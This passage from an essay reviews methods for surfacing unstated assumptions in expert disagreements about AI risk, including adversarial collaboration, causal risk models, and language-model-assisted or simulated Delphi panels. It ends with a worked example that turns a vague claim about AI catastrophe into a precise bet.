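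These are recollections, and they come only from people who finished or nearly finished a project. Isch and colleagues wrote to 87 people, and nobody from an abandoned project replied. Few participants gave up their original theory. One scholar said people don't change their minds much but "just open them a little wider". The blog Replication Index complains in *Scoring Adverserial Collaborations* (2026) that such projects often end with the two sides agreeing only that more research is needed. A project that ends this way could still be a success if it was meant to find out what each side had been assuming rather than to pick a winner.

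Double crux fails when the two people's lists of cruxes don't overlap. In the adversarial collaboration, even the best crux for a typical pair was expected to remove only about a twentieth of their disagreement. Someone whose view rests on dozens of small considerations may have no single belief whose reversal would change that view.

### Drawing the path to harm

An explicit causal model replaces the sentence "AI causes a catastrophe" with a chain of steps. The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project, which published its main report in 2022, did this for the debate as a whole. It drew each claim, such as "AI progress will be sudden", as a box and used arrows to show which claims bear on others. A reader who rejects the conclusion can look for the claim they disagree with. The published map was mainly qualitative, and there seems to be no study of whether people who use it discover assumptions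 they had missed.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* assigns numbers to the steps, as the ransomware study did. Splitting a step can expose an assumption. In the malware pilot, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues separated the chance that criminals could access an AI model's abilities despite its safeguards from the chance that they would succeed once they had access. The experts were told to assume access and estimate only the chance of success. Without that instruction, an expert who trusted the safeguards and one who didn't could have given very different numbers even if they agreed about what the model could do for a criminal.

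People can also make unstated assumptions about how the steps in an argument are linked. Suppose a catastrophe requires seven things to go wrong, and Joel gives each an 80% chance. He multiplies these and gets 0.8⁷, or 21%. Ruth also gives the first an 80% chance, but she thinks a world where it has gone wrong is badly run, so she gives each of the others a 95% chance in that world. She gets 0.8 × 0.95⁶, or 59%. If they compare only their estimates for the first step, they will seem to agree. They need to say whether they are assuming, in each later estimate, that the earlier steps have already gone wrong.

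No risk model covers every path to harm. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* doesn't claim to work for diffuse harms that build up over time, such as disruption of the labour market. Someone who fears a gradual loss of human control could accept every number in a model of cyberattacks and still find that it barely addresses their worry. Whoever chooses the steps in a model also makes assumptions, and respondents who only fill in numbers may never question them. It is better to ask respondents what is missing from the model before asking them for estimates.

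### Language models on real panels

All these methods take a lot of human work, and researchers have begun using language models for some of it. The evidence from real people is more limited than the papers' titles suggest.

*The Human-AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (2025) had small panels of senior experts rate 143 statements about endurance running and 159 about strength and mixed training, and give a reason for each rating. Google's Gemini model summarized published evidence and responded to the same statements. The study's most useful idea is a category called "conditional consensus", for differing ratings that an ordinary Delphi study would record as disagreement, but whose reasons are compatible once the conditions are stated. For example, one coach might approve of a weekly long run with healthy runners in mind, while another disapproves because they are thinking of people returning from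 injury.

The study found such cases mostly through the written reasons and the work of the human facilitator, who coded all the reasons and decided which disagreements the conditions could reconcile. Because only one person did the coding, the study can't show whether another coder would have agreed. The panels also rated only once, so it is unclear whether the coaches would have given matching scores after reading the conditions.

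In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (June 2026), Mellers, Yuan and colleagues gave a language model a larger role. Two groups of researchers disagreed about why people overestimate the share of minority faces in a display. The model extracted each side's claims, organised them to show where they clashed, and suggested experiments, which the researchers refined and ran. The two sides' confidence in the main hypotheses converged after they saw the results. This shows that a model can help opponents agree on a test, but not that stating assumptions changed anyone's mind, because the researchers had also seen new data. Mellers and colleagues say they didn't compare their approach with an ordinary adversarial collaboration.

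A model can also moderate a group discussion. *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics* (Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health) describes the Habermas Machine, which turns individual opinions into a group statement and revises it after criticism. Participants preferred the machine's statements to human-written ones 56% of the time. The machine's statements were clearer and better at presenting the majority's position, but no better at including the minority's. This is a drawback for finding unstated context, because the person who read the question differently will often be in the minority. A statement that everyone accepts could even hide differences in assumptions if each person reads it in their own way.

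The podcast study by Truong and colleagues made the heaviest use of models, which filled in premises that guests never voiced. Nobody asked the guests whether they held those premises. Truong and colleagues point out that the months-long human collaboration also found that the disagreement was more about causes and forecasts than about morals. This gives the method some support, because the two projects used different people and procedures. But their findings match only on broad types of disagreement. To test the method properly, two teams would need to analyse the same interviews and compare the premises they supply.

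### Panels with nobody on them

Some studies use language models instead of people. In *(Ψ) PSI-DELPHI*, a technical report from Kent State University, Khan and Prithula had three models act as a panel that scored how much protection students, educational records, schools and other parts of education deserve. Before scoring, each model had to restate the task, specify its scope and define the key terms. A model that got any of this wrong would be excluded from the panel.

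All three models passed on the first attempt, so the demonstration doesn't show that the check can detect a misunderstanding. The check is still a good idea for human panels, where it would be a quick trial interview for every member. But researchers shouldn't remove people who fail it. If a third of the experts restate a question wrongly, the question needs revising, and their versions are the best guide to what it left out.

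In *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, Ross and Ross (2026) had a single model play five experts on Germany's energy transition, with instructions to argue and not to agree too quickly. The transcripts run to more than 250,000 words and let anyone read how the panel reached each decision, which is rarely possible with a real workshop. However, because one model wrote all five parts, the experts could easily share an assumption that none of them challenges.

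There is also direct evidence that models don't behave like people in such discussions. Flamino, Modi and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the limits of large language models in debating humans*, ran debates among groups of six people, six AI agents, or three of each. The agents kept to the topic better, but people found them less convincing than human debaters, and their behaviour differed measurably from people's. A simulated panel may be an easy way to find weak spots in a draft question, but researchers can't use it to learn what human experts were assuming.

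### From a slogan to a bet

These methods are easier to compare when applied to the same sentence. Ruth says, "AI will probably cause a catastrophe", and Joel disagrees. A friend interviews them, makes the sentence more specific one piece at a time, and asks them both for a new probability after each change. The numbers are invented.

| What the friend settles | Assumption this exposes | Ruth | Joel |
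| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Give a number instead of "probably" | Ruth meant "more likely than not", and Joel thought she meant "almost certainly" | 60% | 1% |
| At least a million people die within a year | Ruth had included mass unemployment, and Joel had counted only extinction | 40% | 2% |
| It happens before 2041 | Ruth was thinking of the whole century | 20% | 2% |
| Misuse counts, as long as AI played an essential part | Joel had left out terrorists who use AI | 20% | 3% |
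| Any AI system counts, including ones nobody has built yet | Joel was picturing today's chatbots | 20% | 4% |
| Allow for whatever governments and companies will really do | Ruth had supposed that nobody would act | 12% | 4% |
| Three named investigators decide, using agreed rules | Neither had thought about who would judge | 12% | 4% |

Trial interviews are enough for most of these steps. The one about governments needs a conditional question, because Ruth may not realise she assumed government inaction when she said 20% until her friend asks what her estimate would be under strict rules. The rule about AI's part in the disaster also needs care, because by 2040 AI may be involved in nearly everything, so almost any disaster could qualify. FRI's extinction question requires that AI be substantially involved within the year before the event, and that the event would have been extremely unlikely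 without it. Ruth and Joel could borrow that wording.

They can now bet. Suppose Joel pays Ruth $92 if the event happens and Ruth pays Joel $8 if it doesn't. Ruth expects to gain 0.12 × 92 − 0.88 × 8, or $4. Joel expects to gain 0.96 × 8 − 0.04 × 92, which is also $4. They both like the bet because they still disagree, but now about the world.

The friend chose a million deaths partly so that someone would be alive to pay the bet. Metaculus, in *Conditional Trees* (2024), lets people forecast whether AI will reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people before 2100, but nobody could expect to collect on a "yes". Metaculus therefore pairs that question with four nearer-term events and asks how each would change the forecast. Ruth and Joel could likewise bet on a nearer-term event and record what each of them would conclude from it.

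### Does precision change the subject?

Ruth might object that the bet doesn't cover her greatest fear, which may be that people will hand over control of their future and never get it back, even if nobody dies. If she loses the bet in 2041, Joel may claim that she was wrong about AI, when she was wrong only about the sentence her friend wrote for the bet.

The objection has force, because precise questions do drift from what was originally meant. McCaslin and colleagues told their writers to preserve the interviewee's meaning, but also to adjust thresholds and remove elements that made a "yes" or a "no" too certain. An expert's rare and terrible warning sign could therefore become a milder and more common one. Isch and colleagues describe the same danger in social science, where researchers measure something narrow and then make broad claims about it. One of their participants admitted that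 the two sides had failed to measure something they should have.

The vague sentence didn't capture Ruth's concern either. Joel heard "extinction" when she said "catastrophe", so her meaning was lost before anyone tried to be precise. A more precise sentence at least lets her see what it leaves out and object.

Ruth can also ask for more than one question. FRI's item about AI systems shutting people out addresses control without requiring any deaths. For example, AI preventing at least 5% of a country's adults from voting in a national election would count as a "yes", as would AI freezing the assets of 1% of its people for more than a year. Ruth can say how much a "yes" would add to her worry. If it would add hardly anything, the question is a bad substitute, however clear it is. Opponents should write such questions together, since each has a reason to notice when the other's wording leaves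 out something important.

This reply works better for some concerns than for others. FRI's scores measure how informative a question is about extinction, which FRI had already defined as a population below 5,000, but not whether extinction was the right thing to ask about. The answer to the item about control might be "yes" if a government deliberately used software to keep its opponents from voting, although Ruth was worried about AI that no government can restrain. She could add a clause to exclude that case, and then another for the next one. If no set of clauses satisfies her, she and Joel can still bet on the parts they have defined, but they will have to keep arguing about the rest in ordinary words.
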